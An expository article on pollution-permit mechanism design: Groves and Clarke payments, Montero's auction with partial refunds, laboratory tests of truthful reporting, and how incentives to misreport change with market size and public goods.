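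Tᵢ(xᵢ) = damage from xᵢ plus the others' planned emissions + the others' reported costs of cutting − Aᵢ.

Like hᵢ, Aᵢ may depend only on the other firms' reports. Montero gives the Clarke version, in which Aᵢ is the lowest total cost of damage and emission cuts that society would bear if firm i did not exist.

When all three firms are truthful, B and C plan to emit 3 each, and A's tax for emitting x is (6 + x)²/2 − 15. At x = 3 the tax is 25.5, as before, and rises at a rate of 9 per unit. A would gain 6 by emitting 3 but only 5 by emitting 2 or 4, so it emits 3 as planned.

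A could also lie first and then choose its emissions freely. If it claims that its line starts at 16, the regulator plans for A to emit 6 and the others 2 each, and A's tax becomes (4 + x)²/2 + 4. Emitting 6 would leave A with a gain of zero. Its best choice after the lie is to emit 4, which gives it a gain of 4, while telling the truth would have given it a gain of 6. The lie costs A money because the others cut more than they should, and A's tax includes the cost of those cuts.

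Unlike Kwerel's scheme, this one doesn't require a competitive permit market, rising marginal damage or falling willingness to pay. It also works when emissions do unequal harm. If a unit from A did 1.5 times as much harm as one from B or C, the efficient plan would be for B and C to emit 4 units each and A none. A's first unit would then add 12 to its tax, which equals what that unit is worth to A. However, the regulator must write a separate tax schedule for each firm and be able to observe what each firm emits.

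Dasgupta and colleagues also considered regulators with aims other than maximizing total benefits minus damage. For such regulators, it may be impossible to align a firm's goal with their own. Truthful reporting can still be at least locally best for a firm if the regulator wants it to emit more when emissions are worth more to it. If the regulator instead wanted the firms that value emissions most to emit least, no tax could get those firms to report that value truthfully.

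### No other rule does both jobs

Laffont and Green (1977), in *Characterization of Satisfactory Mechanisms for the Revelation of Preferences for Public Goods*, showed that Groves mechanisms are the only ones that give participants dominant strategies and always reach an efficient outcome. A regulator that insists on both properties can therefore choose only hᵢ, the part of firm i's payment that doesn't depend on its own report.

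In the example, suppose A raises the start of its reported line by a tiny amount ε above 12. It gets 2ε/3 more permits, and B and C lose 6ε, since another permit is worth 9 to them. A's bill must also rise by 6ε, because A would gain by exaggerating if it rose by less and by understating if it rose by more. The same reasoning applies wherever the line starts, so it determines how the bill changes with A's report. The only free part of the bill is hᵢ, a constant that doesn't depend on that report.

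Laffont and Green's proof relied on firms having a very wide range of possible values. A regulator usually knows something about those values, for instance that each additional permit is worth less to a firm than the last. Holmström asked whether such knowledge would allow other mechanisms and found that it usually would not. Groves mechanisms remain the only ones as long as any possible set of values can be changed smoothly into any other without leaving the range of possibilities. This condition holds even when the regulator knows that every firm's willingness to pay falls in a straight line as it gets more permits.

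Mechanisms other than Groves can work when a participant's possible values are separate points. If the regulator knew that A's line started at either 12 or 16, it could charge anywhere from 20.4 to 31.1 more for the higher report, and A would still tell the truth. The Clarke payment, which adds 25.8, is within that range. Holmström also constructed an example with a kink in one participant's values in which a non-Groves scheme works. He regarded his theorem as bad news, because it means that a regulator that wants dominant strategies must accept the drawbacks of Groves mechanisms.

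### What truthfulness depends on

The proof assumes that firm i knows vᵢ and that vᵢ does not depend on what other firms know. Economists call this the private-values assumption, and it fails when a permit's value to a firm depends on who else holds one.

The proof also adds money to benefits one for one, so it assumes that a firm values each euro of payment the same however much it has already paid. This assumption fails for a firm that is short of cash. If A could raise only 20, it could not pay the 24.75 that a truthful report would require, and it would do better to understate its demand and get about 2.46 permits. Clarke similarly assumed that households' demand for the public good does not change with their income.

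Each firm must also act alone. If A reports that it wants exactly 3 permits at any price, its own bill stays the same, but the bills of B and C fall from 24.75 to 22.5 each. A gains nothing from this by itself, but it might do it if B and C did the same in return. Vickrey saw that this could happen among traders who are confident that the price will be within a narrow range.

Finally, firms must believe that the regulator will follow the rule. A truthful report shows the regulator exactly how much more it could have charged, so a firm that expects next year's bill to reflect this has a reason to understate now. Firms must also trust the calculation, since each firm's bill depends on reports it cannot see. Vickrey worried that even in the sale of a single object, the seller could insert a false bid just below the top one. He proposed that a trusted third party hold the bids and that the seller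 show the winner the second-highest one. A corrupt official could also let the top two bidders see each other's bids and pay the runner-up to withdraw, which would lower the price to the third-highest bid.

### Money left over

With the fixed cap, the three firms pay 74.25 in total. This is less than the 81 that honest bidding in a uniform-price auction would raise, but someone still has to keep the money. Vickrey's agency, by contrast, would run at a loss because it would pay sellers more than the competitive price and charge buyers less. In general, the payments in a Groves mechanism don't add up to zero.

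A government that can keep a surplus has no difficulty with this. Montero explains that the regulator's objective is known, so the regulator can absorb or supply the money without changing any firm's incentives. But firms often demand the revenue back, and the obvious way to return it removes the incentive to report truthfully. If the regulator refunds the total in equal thirds, A ends up with 31.5 by reporting truthfully and about 32.1 by claiming that its line starts at 13, because the refund returns a third of the higher bill its claim brings.

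A firm's refund must therefore not depend on its own report. Montero suggests calculating what the other firms would have paid if firm i had not taken part, and giving firm i the average of those payments. In the fixed-cap example, each firm gets back 23.6, for a total of 70.9, and 3.4 of the revenue is left over. If the cap depends on the reports, each firm gets 28, so refunds total 84 while revenue is only 76.5, and the regulator runs a deficit. For identical firms with straight-line demand and marginal damage, Montero finds that refunds can range from 60% to 150% of revenue with three firms, but only from 99% to 101% with a hundred. A regulator that cannot risk a deficit can announce in advance that it will return only a fixed fraction of the revenue. Clarke had proposed paying out the expected surplus before anyone reports, which leaves only the difference between the expected and the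 actual surplus.

A regulator generally has to give up dominant strategies to balance the budget exactly. Dasgupta and colleagues say this is true of their own taxes and add that Kwerel's scheme does not balance its budget either. Groves and Ledyard (1977), in *Optimal Allocation of Public Goods*, settled for a Nash equilibrium to solve the public-good problem. In their model, people buy ordinary goods in competitive markets and send the government messages about the public good. The government sets the amount of the good and everyone's taxes by fixed rules that people know or can find out. Each person takes the others' messages as given, much as a small buyer takes prices as given, and in equilibrium it is in each person's interest to reveal their true marginal willingness to pay.

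In the first version of Groves and Ledyard's mechanism, people had to report their willingness to pay at every level of the good, and the budget might not balance. A second version fixed both problems, but it made a person's best message depend on what the others send, which is not the case in a Groves mechanism. Laffont and Maskin (1982), in *Nash and dominant strategy implementation*, call Nash equilibrium a considerably weaker concept for this reason, but note that it has allowed more encouraging results. Groves and Ledyard did not propose using their mechanism directly, because it lacked a procedure by which people could find the equilibrium. Vernon Smith had built such a procedure for a simpler version, and in his experiments small groups reached the optimum quickly.

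## An auction that returns part of the payment

Regulators would find it hard to explain Clarke payments, or the firm-by-firm taxes that Dasgupta and colleagues designed, to the firms that pay them. Montero knew of no government that had applied such a scheme or was considering one. His own auction, published in 2008, charges the same amounts in a more familiar way. Firms bid in a uniform-price auction, all pay the clearing price, and the regulator then refunds part of each firm's payment. Refunds had a precedent, since the American sulphur auction already returned its revenue to the utilities. Montero's formula sets the refund so that honest bidding is a dominant strategy, however many firms there are.

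### One firm

Suppose a single owner buys all three firms in the running example. The X-th permit is worth 12 − X/3 to the owner, and marginal damage is still X. The owner submits a demand schedule, and the regulator issues the number of permits, l, at which reported willingness to pay equals marginal damage, D′(l). The owner pays D′(l) for each permit and gets back a fraction α(l) of the total payment. If the owner bids honestly, it receives 9 permits at a price of 9 each and pays 81 before the refund.

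With no refund, the owner would understate its demand, buy about 5.1 permits and pay 5.1 for each. With a full refund, it would ask for 36 permits, as many as it would use without regulation. The right fraction of the payment to return is between these two extremes.

Montero found it by working backwards from the efficient result. The owner's net payment is (1 − α(l)) · D′(l) · l. For the owner to want the efficient number of permits, this payment must rise with each further permit by the harm that permit does, D′(l). A payment that always rises at the rate D′(l) is the total damage, D(l), plus a constant. The constant only moves a lump sum between the owner and the regulator, so Montero set it to zero:

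α(l) = 1 − D(l) / (D′(l) · l)

Nine units do 40.5 of damage, so the auction returns 1 − 40.5/81, or one half, of the payment. The owner's gain from l permits is then 12l − l²/6 − l²/2, which is largest at 9 permits.

The fraction of the payment refunded depends on how marginal damage changes as emissions rise. If every unit does the same harm, price times quantity equals the damage, so the refund is zero and the auction works like a tax. If marginal damage rises from zero in a straight line, the refund is one half at any quantity. If marginal damage rises with the square of emissions, the refund is two thirds.

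The owner doesn't have to know the damage function, as long as it believes the regulator will charge it for whatever harm results.

### Several firms

When there are several firms, the regulator repeats the calculation for each, using that firm's residual supply in place of marginal damage. In the example, the regulator is willing to issue p permits at price p, and firms B and C together ask for 24 − 2p. That leaves 3p − 24 for firm A, so if A takes x permits, the price is 8 + x/3. This formula does not depend on A's own bid.

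The regulator finds where A's reported demand line, 12 − x, crosses A's residual supply line, which is at 3 permits and a price of 9. It repeats this for B and C and finds the same price each time, so the auction can have one clearing price. The prices match because every crossing corresponds to the point where total reported demand meets marginal damage.

Montero calls the area under A's residual supply line its residual damage, Dᵢ. For x permits it is 8x + x²/6, or 25.5 for 3 permits. This equals the Clarke payment with an open cap. The refund formula has the same form as before:

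αᵢ = 1 − Dᵢ(xᵢ) / (p · xᵢ) = 1 − 25.5/27 = 1/18

A therefore pays 27, gets back 1.5 and bears 25.5, the harm it does to everyone else.

The refund removes A's reason to keep the price down by buying fewer permits. Each further permit A buys raises the price of all x permits by 1/3, and that increase costs A x/3. The refund, x²/6, grows by x/3 with each further permit, so the two cancel. A flat refund of 1/18 of any bill would grow too slowly to offset the price increase, and A would still do best to buy only about 2.7 permits.

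The table shows three outcomes that A could produce by changing its report while B and C report truthfully. Reporting truthfully gives A the best of the three only when A gets the refund.

| A's permits | Price | Bill | Refund | Gain without refund | Gain with refund |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.4 (understating) | 8.8 | 21.12 | 0.96 | 4.80 | 5.76 |
| 3 (truthful) | 9 | 27 | 1.50 | 4.50 | 6.00 |
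| 6 (overstating) | 10 | 60 | 6.00 | −6.00 | 0 |

If B and C lie, A's residual supply line moves, but the refund still cancels A's effect on the price, so A still does best by telling the truth.

Firms of different sizes get back different fractions of their payments. Suppose A's line really starts at 16, so that the efficient price is 10 and the shares are 6, 2 and 2. A gets back 6 of the 60 it pays, or 10%, while B and C each get back 0.67 of the 20 they pay, or about 3%. A therefore pays 9 per permit and the other two pay 9.67. All three value their last permit at 10, so they have no reason to trade afterwards. But the regulator would have to defend a rule under which the largest buyer pays the least per permit.

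### How fast the refund shrinks

For n identical firms with straight-line demand, Montero gives the fraction as

α(n) = ½ · p̄ / ((n − 1) · h · x⁰ + n · p̄)

where p̄ is the price at which nobody wants a permit, x⁰ is total emissions without regulation, and h is the steepness of marginal damage. If marginal damage rises exactly as steeply as total willingness to pay falls, this reduces to 1/(4n − 2). The refund is then one half for a single firm, 10% for three firms, 2.6% for ten and less than 0.3% for a hundred.

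The running example has three firms, but A's refund is only 5.6% of its payment, compared with Montero's 10%, because marginal damage is three times as steep as total demand. When both are straight lines, a firm's refund is half the amount its presence raises the price, multiplied by the number of permits it buys. B and C alone would bring the price to 8, and A raises it to 9. If marginal damage were X/3 instead of X, B and C alone would bring the price to 4.8, and A would raise it to 6. A would then pay 36 for 6 permits and get back 3.6, or 10%.

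### A fixed cap

The auction also works when the regulator cannot change the total number of permits. With a cap of 9, A's residual supply line is 7.5 + x/2, and its refund on 3 permits is 2.25. Its net payment is 24.75, the same as under Vickrey's rule for a fixed supply. The one exception Montero notes is a single firm with no competitors, which would report no demand and get every permit for free. This doesn't affect the allocation, because the firm would have received the whole cap anyway.

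Under a fixed cap, the taxes that Dasgupta and colleagues proposed become a fee with a quota, because damage is in effect zero up to the cap and unlimited beyond it. If all three firms report truthfully, A owes 24.75 whether it emits 3 units or none, and no payment would allow it to emit a fourth. A firm whose costs rise after it has reported cannot emit more, whereas a firm holding Montero's permits could buy another from a competitor.

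Montero's stronger objection is that the taxes can fail to divide a fixed cap efficiently. In his example, every firm reports that cutting its emissions to an equal share of the cap costs nothing. The taxes fall to zero, no firm gains by changing its report, and firms that value permits more get no more of them. But his own auction has the same weakness. If A, B and C each bid for exactly 3 permits at any price, each firm's residual supply line offers it 3 permits at a price of zero, so the refund returns its whole payment. As with Clarke payments, each firm gains only from the others' false reports.

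### Public money and new technology

A refund costs more than its face value if the government has to replace the money with taxes that harm the economy elsewhere. If each unit refunded costs society an extra λ, Montero finds that the regulator should divide the usual fraction by 1 + λ. In the single-owner example, a λ of 0.25 lowers the refund from 50% to 40%. The owner then holds back its demand slightly and buys about 7.8 permits instead of 9. Montero adds that a regulator with some prior knowledge of the firm's costs could generally do better.

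Firms can also spend money now to make later emissions cuts cheaper. In Montero's scheme, the regulator auctions the next period's permits before firms invest, and asks each firm for a demand schedule at every level of investment it might choose. A firm that pays exactly for the harm it does to others keeps the rest of what its investment earns, so it invests the efficient amount. If damage later turns out higher or lower than expected, the regulator can buy or sell permits through the same auction, but it can't undo investments firms have already made.

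### The laboratory test

In *Tell the Truth or Not?* (2019), Requate, Camacho-Cuena and colleagues tested the auction on 623 undergraduates at a Malaysian university. Each student played a firm, either alone or in an industry of two or three. A firm's x-th permit was worth 10 · (M − x), where M was the amount the firm would emit without regulation. M was 18, 22 or 26, and only the firm knew its value. Marginal damage was 10X. Apart from the scale, this is the running example with M in place of 12.

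Each firm reported a single number, its M. A computer then treated all the reports as true and calculated the efficient total number of permits and each firm's share. In some groups the permits were free, in others firms paid the full price, and in the rest they paid the full price and got Montero's refund. The experiment tested each of these three rules with nine combinations of firms, for a total of 27 treatments.

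The instructions said only that the regulator would follow a specific rule. The students could explore its effects with an on-screen profit calculator. They played three practice rounds and twenty real ones. Four of the real rounds, drawn at random, determined their earnings.

The table gives average results over the last ten rounds for industries in which every firm had an M of 22. Efficiency is the lowest possible sum of damage and cleaning costs divided by the actual sum.

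| | Free permits | Full price | Full price with refund |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average report, one firm | 43.4 | 14.7 | 22.1 |
| Average report, two firms | 65.9 | 18.9 | 21.5 |
| Average report, three firms | 78.4 | 20.4 | 21.5 |
| Efficiency, one firm | 0.51 | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| Efficiency, two firms | 0.34 | 0.97 | 0.92 |
| Efficiency, three firms | 0.30 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

Across all treatments, firms with free permits overstated M by 93–100% when alone, 162–246% in pairs and 221–296% in threes. Firms that paid the full price understated it by 29–33% when alone, 3–15% in pairs and 7–12% in threes. With Montero's refund, average reports ranged from 3% below the true value to 8% above it.

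Requate and colleagues cite an example from outside the laboratory. The US Environmental Protection Agency surveyed polluters before its sulphur programme, and firms overstated or overestimated their costs. As a result, the expected permit prices were far too high and the agency set the cap much too loose.

The students behaved much as the theory predicts. The researchers could not reject the equilibrium prediction for any treatment at the 5% level, though they note that this does not prove it. The students learned most slowly with free permits and three firms, where the predicted report was about four times the true one and they took more than ten rounds to come near that prediction.

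The students also showed no sign of collusion. When three firms of 22 paid the full price, the group would have earned the most if each had reported 12.6, but the average report was 20.4. With the refund, the group would have earned the most at 13.2, but the average report was 21.5. Montero had argued that even a cartel would choose the efficient total if its members could pay one another.

For a single firm, the refund raised efficiency from about 0.9 to nearly 1. For two or three firms, Requate and colleagues found no systematic difference between selling with and without the refund. Their own calculations predict this, although they call it a surprise. In equilibrium, understatement at the full price raises the total social cost by 11% for one firm of 22, by 1% for two and by 0.2% for three. The students' ordinary mistakes were large enough to hide a gap of 0.2%.

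### What it means for three to six firms

Some permit markets are this small. Requate and colleagues mention an Ontario cap on six generating stations that all belonged to one company, and tradable water pollution rights among four treatment plants at Lake Dillon in Colorado. A regulator of such a market could reasonably conclude from the experiment that a plain sale is good enough if the firms are of similar size and the cap responds to their bids. Under those conditions, three equal firms in the running example lose about 1% of the possible net gain by holding back, and six equal firms with the same total demand lose less than 0.2%.

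The loss grows quickly if one firm dominates. Suppose one of the six firms makes up two thirds of demand at every price and the other five share the rest equally. The efficient result is still 9 permits at a price of 9, with 6 for the large firm. If the small firms bid honestly, the large one does best by buying 4 permits at a price of 8, and the net gain to society falls from 54 to 52. The refund that would keep the large firm honest is a sixth of its bill, compared with 2.4% for each of six equal firms. The most lopsided industry in the experiment had firms of 18 and 26.

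In every treatment, the cap also depended on the reports, whereas most real programmes fix it in advance. If the cap in the six-firm example is fixed at 9, the large firm buys only 3.6 permits, at a price of 6.6. Society loses 4.3 of the 54, and the large firm would now need a refund of a third of its bill to bid honestly.

The students reported only one number each, which also removed most of the ways real bidders can misreport. The regulator already knew how steeply each firm's line fell, so the students could not bid the steep schedules that allow low-price equilibria in a uniform-price auction. Requate and colleagues leave open whether, if firms had to submit whole schedules, the refund would still work well and a plain sale would still match it. They recommend the refund especially for highly concentrated industries, and a sale at the full price for large carbon markets.

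For three to six firms, the evidence supports using the refund when one firm accounts for a large share of demand or the cap is fixed. Otherwise, the refund has little benefit, though it also costs the regulator little.

### Use that nobody can measure firm by firm

The auction assumes that the regulator can check each firm's emissions against its permits. Often it can't, as when fertilizer leaches from many farms into one lake or fishing boats land part of their catch illegally, but it may still be able to measure the total.

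Earlier economists proposed taxing every firm on measured total pollution. A firm that pollutes more then raises its own tax, so it has a reason to cut back. But the regulator doesn't know the efficient total, so it has to adjust the tax until it finds the right level. Firms that anticipate these adjustments can change their behaviour to influence the next tax.

*An auction mechanism for allocation of unobserved use of a common resource* (Hansen 2014) suggests using a Montero-type auction to find the total and a tax only to enforce it. Firms bid for permits as before. *A Montero auction mechanism for regulating unobserved use of the commons* (Hansen 2015) applies the tax to the difference between the permits issued and the total use the regulator observes.

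Suppose the auction has issued 3 permits to each firm, and every firm must pay 9 for each unit by which total emissions exceed 9. A fourth unit is worth about 8.5 to A but would cost it 9 in tax, so A stays within its permits. One drawback is that B and C would also pay 9 each for A's excess. Another is that A may emit a fourth unit if it expects B to use only 2 of its 3 permits, because total emissions would then not exceed 9 and no tax would be due.

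Hansen describes compliance by every firm as the only focal equilibrium, the one firms would naturally expect of each other. Honest bidding is a dominant strategy only if the firms comply, so the result is weaker than Montero's original one.

*An Auction Mechanism for the Commons* (2007) extends the auction to permits that firms cannot trade and to firms whose activities directly harm one another. Belay, Abate and Jensen (2020), in *A Montero Auction Mechanism to Regulate Antimicrobial Consumption in Agriculture*, apply it to antibiotics on livestock farms, where farmers ignore how much their own use adds to resistance. They argue that most earlier proposals for regulating antibiotic use are inefficient or nearly impossible to carry out, mainly because those proposals do not account for farmers' private information.

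## Why a small participant gains almost nothing by misreporting

If thousands of farms bid in Montero's auction, each farm's refund would be a tiny fraction of its bill, because the refund only has to cancel the farm's own effect on the price, and one farm among thousands has hardly any. With that many bidders, a regulator could leave out the refund, sell every permit at one price and still get nearly honest bids.

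### The argument, one premise at a time

In a uniform-price auction, a firm that took the price as given would want exactly the number of permits on its true demand line at that price. A firm can therefore gain from misreporting its demand only by moving the price.

A firm with a small share of demand barely moves the price. If it gives up some permits, the other firms take them at a price only slightly lower than before. The lower price saves the firm money only on the few permits it still buys, and most of the benefit goes to the other firms.

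In the thirty-firm version of the example, each firm values its x-th permit at 12 − 10x million dollars, and the cap is 9 permits. If all firms bid honestly, each gets 0.3 permits at a price of 9 million dollars per permit. Each firm then pays 2.7 million dollars for permits worth 3.15 million to it, a gain of 450,000 dollars.

If the other 29 firms bid honestly, they ask for 34.8 − 2.9p permits at price p, so a firm that takes x permits faces a price of about 8.897 + 0.345x. It does best by buying about 0.290 permits, 3% fewer than if it bid honestly, which lowers the price from 9 to about 8.997. This saves the firm about 970 dollars on the permits it still buys, but the permits it gives up would have earned it about 470 dollars. Misreporting therefore raises the firm's gain by about 500 dollars, or 0.1%. A firm that held back more than 6.5% of its demand would do worse than if it bid honestly.

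When all firms have straight-line demand curves that start at the same value, a firm with share s of demand can raise its gain by at most a fraction s²/(1 − s²) by misreporting, if its rivals report honestly. The share is squared because a small share limits both how much the firm can profitably withhold and how much each withheld permit lowers the price.

The table applies this to industries of equal firms with the same total demand. It also gives the price in the straight-line equilibrium, where every firm holds back, and the discount a firm would get on the uniform price under Clarke payments.

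| Equal firms | Best amount to hold back, if others are honest | Increase in gain | Price if all hold back | Clarke discount |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 25% | 12.5% | 6.00 | 8.3% |
| 10 | 9% | 1.0% | 8.63 | 1.9% |
| 30 | 3% | 0.1% | 8.89 | 0.6% |
| 100 | 1% | 0.01% | 8.97 | 0.2% |

With thirty firms, the equilibrium price is 0.107 lower than it would be if all firms reported honestly, which is 32 times the drop that one firm would cause by misreporting alone. Each firm gains 7% more than it would if all were honest, and the public loses about 1 of the 81 it could have raised. The public's loss can therefore be noticeable even when no single firm has much to gain by lying, though it is small compared with the loss of 27 when there are three firms.

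### How fast the gain shrinks

Economists had long assumed that people in large markets take prices as given. *The Incentives for Price-Taking Behavior in Large Exchange Economies* (Postlewaite and Roberts, 1976) examines how much a consumer could gain by trying to influence prices instead, in an economy where people trade goods they already own. Stating one's true demand is generally not the best reply to everyone else's behaviour, but the gain from manipulating the price goes to zero as the number of consumers grows, if either of two conditions holds. The first is that the economy grows by replication, meaning that every type of consumer multiplies in the same proportion. The second is that the economy approaches a limit at which equilibrium prices are continuous, so that a slight change in demand changes them only slightly.

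A permit market can fail both conditions. Suppose thirty firms can each use up to 0.301 permits, which they value at 12 per permit. Together they want 9.03 permits, just over the cap of 9, so the price is 12 and no firm gains anything. If one firm asks for only 0.27, total demand falls to 8.999, below the cap, and the price drops to zero. That firm gets permits worth 3.24 for free. Three hundred firms would not help if their total demand were even closer to the cap. Replicating the market would prevent this, because the excess demand would grow with the market. Eleven copies would have an excess of 0.33 permits, more than any one firm wants, so no firm could bring down the price alone.

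Rustichini, Satterthwaite and Williams (1994), in *Convergence to Efficiency in a Simple Market with Incomplete Information*, showed how quickly misreporting shrinks as a market grows. In their model, m buyers and m sellers report what an item is worth to them, and the price equates reported demand and supply. Each trader knows only their own value and misreports it to move the price in their favor. In any equilibrium, the amount by which a trader misreports is at most a fixed multiple of 1/m, and the resulting efficiency loss is at most a fixed multiple of 1/m². Satterthwaite and Williams (1989), in *The Rate of Convergence to Efficiency in the Buyer's Bid Double Auction*, had already found the 1/m bound on misreporting for one version of this market.

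The permit auction follows the same pattern. In its linear equilibrium, each of n firms understates its demand by a fraction 1/(n − 1). If the firms' demand lines start at different values, some permits go to firms that value them less, and the loss is a fraction 1/(n − 1)² of the gain from dividing permits efficiently rather than equally. That fraction is a quarter with three firms and about 0.1% with thirty. The loss shrinks faster than the misreport because the first misallocated permits are worth almost as much to the firms that get them as to the firms that should have.

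A working paper with the same title, under Rustichini's name, compares this market with two others. With m traders on each side, the efficiency loss shrinks in proportion to 1/m² in this market, but only 1/m if buyers and sellers face two different prices, and 1/√m if the price is fixed in advance. Nobody has a reason to misreport when the price is fixed, because no report can change it, but a fixed price also makes no use of what the traders know. With 10,000 traders on each side, 1/√m is 0.01 and 1/m² is 0.00000001, so a rule that uses slightly false reports can be far more efficient than one that gives nobody a reason to lie.

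### Honest if the price is out of reach

An auction is strategy-proof if honest bidding is a dominant strategy, and uniform-price auctions are not strategy-proof. In *Strategy-proofness in the Large*, Azevedo and Budish (2019) propose a weaker standard as a second-best for market designers. It requires truthful reporting to be a dominant strategy for any participant who regards the mechanism's prices as independent of their own report. These can be ordinary prices or statistics that play a similar role, for example in assigning pupils to schools.

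The mathematical version relaxes strategy-proofness in two ways. First, honesty only has to be nearly optimal, meaning that the possible gain from lying falls below any chosen positive amount once the market is large enough. Second, this only has to hold on average, not against every possible set of reports. The average is over other participants' reports, drawn independently from any single distribution that gives every report a positive probability.

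Uniform pricing meets this standard. If a firm in the thirty-firm example believes the price will be 9 whatever it does, reporting its true demand line gets it 0.3 permits, exactly what it wants at that price. The same is true at any other price, so the firm does not have to guess the price.

Under pay-as-bid pricing, a small firm can gain by misreporting however large the market is. A firm that bids its true demand line pays 12 for the first fraction of a permit and slightly less for each further fraction, so it pays 3.15 for 0.3 permits worth 3.15 and gains nothing. If it expects the clearing price to be 9, it can instead bid just over 9 for all 0.3 permits and keep almost all of the 0.45 by which their value exceeds their cost at that price. This gain doesn't depend on moving the clearing price, so it would be the same share of the firm's stake with 30,000 firms as with thirty. Every firm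 has to forecast the clearing price to bid well.

Giving permits away according to reported demand fails for a similar reason. One of the thirty firms can claim that its line starts at 21.2 instead of 12. The calculated price rises only from 9 to 9.23, but the firm's allocation rises from 0.3 permits to the 1.2 it would use without regulation. Its gain more than doubles, from 3.15 to 7.2. More firms make this worse, as in Requate and colleagues' experiment, because each one takes less notice of its own effect on the calculated price.

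Azevedo and Budish's second relaxation matters too, because steep bids can hold the price at zero however many firms there are. With thirty firms, the price would be zero if each bid 261 − 870q, which is 87 times as steep as its true line. A firm that bid honestly against these rivals would get 0.525 permits at a price of 6.75 and gain 1.38, whereas submitting the same steep bid would earn it 3.15. Independent draws from one distribution rule this out, because the distribution stays the same as the market grows, while the bids needed to hold the price at zero must become ever steeper relative to the firms' true lines. A regulator whose bidders meet at every auction can't assume that their bids are independent.

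### Thirty firms that are not small

All these results depend on every participant's share of demand going to zero, which doesn't happen if one participant stays large, however many others join. The economist Marek Weretka notes that the usual informal argument for price-taking, that each trader is too small to affect prices, does not apply to an economy with few traders.

Suppose one of the thirty firms accounts for half of demand at every price and the other 29 share the rest equally. If every firm bids honestly, the price is still 9 and the large firm gets 4.5 permits. If only the others bid honestly, the large firm does best by buying just 3 permits, which lowers the price to 8 and raises its gain by a third, from 6.75 to 9. It then values its last permit at 10 while the small firms value theirs at 8, and this misallocation reduces the total value of the permits by 1.5. A small firm's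 best misreport against honest rivals would raise its gain by only 0.03%, so the large firm can distort the price even when the other 29 have almost no reason to misreport.

In such a market, the regulator has to worry about the large firm's incentives and can mostly ignore the others. By the formula above, misreporting can raise a firm's gain by about 1% if it has 10% of demand, about 4% if it has 20%, and 33% if it has 50%. There is no threshold share at which firms stop reporting honestly, but the gain from misreporting climbs steeply above a fifth of the market.

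A firm with a thirtieth of demand can still gain 500 dollars by misreporting. Whether it tries depends on what it costs to find the right bid. Hiring someone to estimate the rivals' demand would cost far more than that, but a company that already uses software to prepare its bids could have the software shade them at every auction for almost nothing. The theorems limit the gain from lying but don't imply that firms will forgo it.

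Firms that act together are a bigger concern. If ten of the thirty firms bid as a group, they have a third of total demand and face the same choice as one large firm in the three-firm example. By holding back together, they can each gain 12.5%, more than a hundred times what a single small firm could gain. One broker bidding for all ten would be enough, even without a formal cartel. To tell whether bidders are small, a regulator therefore has to count the people or systems that decide on bids, which may be far fewer than the companies on the register.

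### When more participants make it worse

As the number of participants grows, manipulation becomes less of a problem with private goods but more of one with public goods, where people are asked to pay for something they will all share. Green, Kohlberg and Laffont (1976) describe this contrast in *Partial Equilibrium Approach to the Free-Rider Problem*. Roberts (1976) took up the public-goods case in *The incentives for correct revelation of preferences and the number of consumers*, published the same year as his paper with Postlewaite.

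In the earlier example of two towns that wanted a tighter cap, either town would have lost the tighter cap by reporting nothing. Suppose instead that 13,000 households each value the tighter cap at 1,000 dollars, and industry would gain 10 million dollars from the looser one. The tighter cap is efficient because it is worth 13 million to the households. If the regulator charges each household whatever it reports, a household that reports zero saves 1,000 dollars and still gets the tighter cap, because the reported total only falls to 12.999 million. Every household can reason this way, and if they all do, the reported total falls far below 10 million.

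A firm that understates its demand for permits gets fewer of them, and this loss deters a small firm from understating. A household that understates how much it values clean air, however, still breathes the same air as everyone else. As the number of households grows, the chance that one household's report changes the decision shrinks toward zero, but the household still saves just as much by understating.

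### Buying everyone's consent

The difficulty remains even if the people affected can be paid to agree. *Pollution claim settlements under private information* (Rob, 1989) studies bargains between a polluter and the people it would harm. *Asymmetric Information Bargaining Problems with Many Agents* (Mailath and Postlewaite, 1990) proves a general result for yes-or-no decisions that need everybody's agreement. If each person privately knows what a "yes" is worth to them, and these values are independent, then under very mild conditions the probability of an efficient "yes" goes to zero as the number of people grows.

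In an example with invented numbers, a planned plant is worth 800 dollars per neighbour to its owner. Each neighbour would suffer either 1,000 dollars of harm or none, with equal chances, and only that neighbour knows which. The plant can open only if every neighbour signs.

With two neighbours, the plant is worth 1,600 dollars and the owner can offer a workable deal. The plant opens unless both neighbours claim harm. If it opens, a neighbour who claims harm gets 1,000 dollars and one who claims none gets 500. An unharmed neighbour who tells the truth always gets 500, because the plant is then sure to open. One who lies gets 1,000 only if the other neighbour claims no harm, which happens half the time, so lying gains nothing on average. The owner pays at most 1,500, and the plant stays closed only when the harm would be 2,000, which is more than the plant is worth.

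With 10,000 neighbours, the plant is worth 8 million dollars and would do about 5 million of harm, so it should almost certainly open. A harmed neighbour won't sign for less than 1,000 dollars. An unharmed one can demand the same, because one more claim in 10,000 has almost no effect on whether the plant opens. The owner would have to pay nearly everyone 1,000 dollars, about 10 million in total, so the plant isn't built and misreporting leads to too little pollution.

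### Why the Clarke payment still shrinks

Tideman and Tullock (1976), in *A New and Superior Process for Making Social Choices*, reached a much more optimistic conclusion about large groups. They considered Clarke's method for choosing how much of a public good to buy, which assigns each participant a share of the cost and charges extra to anyone who changes the outcome.

Let Q be total spending and N the number of voters. Suppose a voter's assigned share of each dollar differs by a small amount e from what the last dollar is worth to them. The voter then shifts total spending by an amount proportional to e, and their payment is half that shift multiplied by e. Under plausible assumptions about demand, the payment is about Q · e². Tideman and Tullock thought it implausible that e² would average more than 1/N², so a typical payment is about Q/N². This is 1/N of the voter's ordinary share of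 the cost, Q/N, so all the payments together add up to about one voter's share. If Americans had voted this way on the federal budget of the time, the payments would have totaled about 2,000 dollars, or a thousandth of a penny each.

The estimate holds only if no participant has an unusually large stake. For example, a town directly downwind of a power station could have a marginal value far from its assigned share, and its payment would then be far larger than average.

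Green and colleagues studied yes-or-no decisions and got a different total. They assumed that each person's value for a project, which can be positive or negative, is drawn independently from a bell-shaped distribution centred on zero. The expected total of the Clarke payments is then about 0.2σ√N, where N is the number of people and σ is the standard deviation of one person's value. For 10,000 people and a σ of 1,000 dollars, that is about 20,000 dollars in total, or 2 dollars each. If the average value isn't zero, payments per person shrink much faster as N grows, because hardly anyone's report changes the decision.

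These findings do not contradict Mailath and Postlewaite's impossibility result, because they concern different rules. Mailath and Postlewaite require everyone's consent, while Clarke's method makes voters pay their assigned share of the cost whether or not they want the good, and does not compensate those who lose the vote. Tideman and Tullock acknowledged that their process could therefore let a majority confiscate a house to make a park, and suggested constitutional limits on what people could propose.

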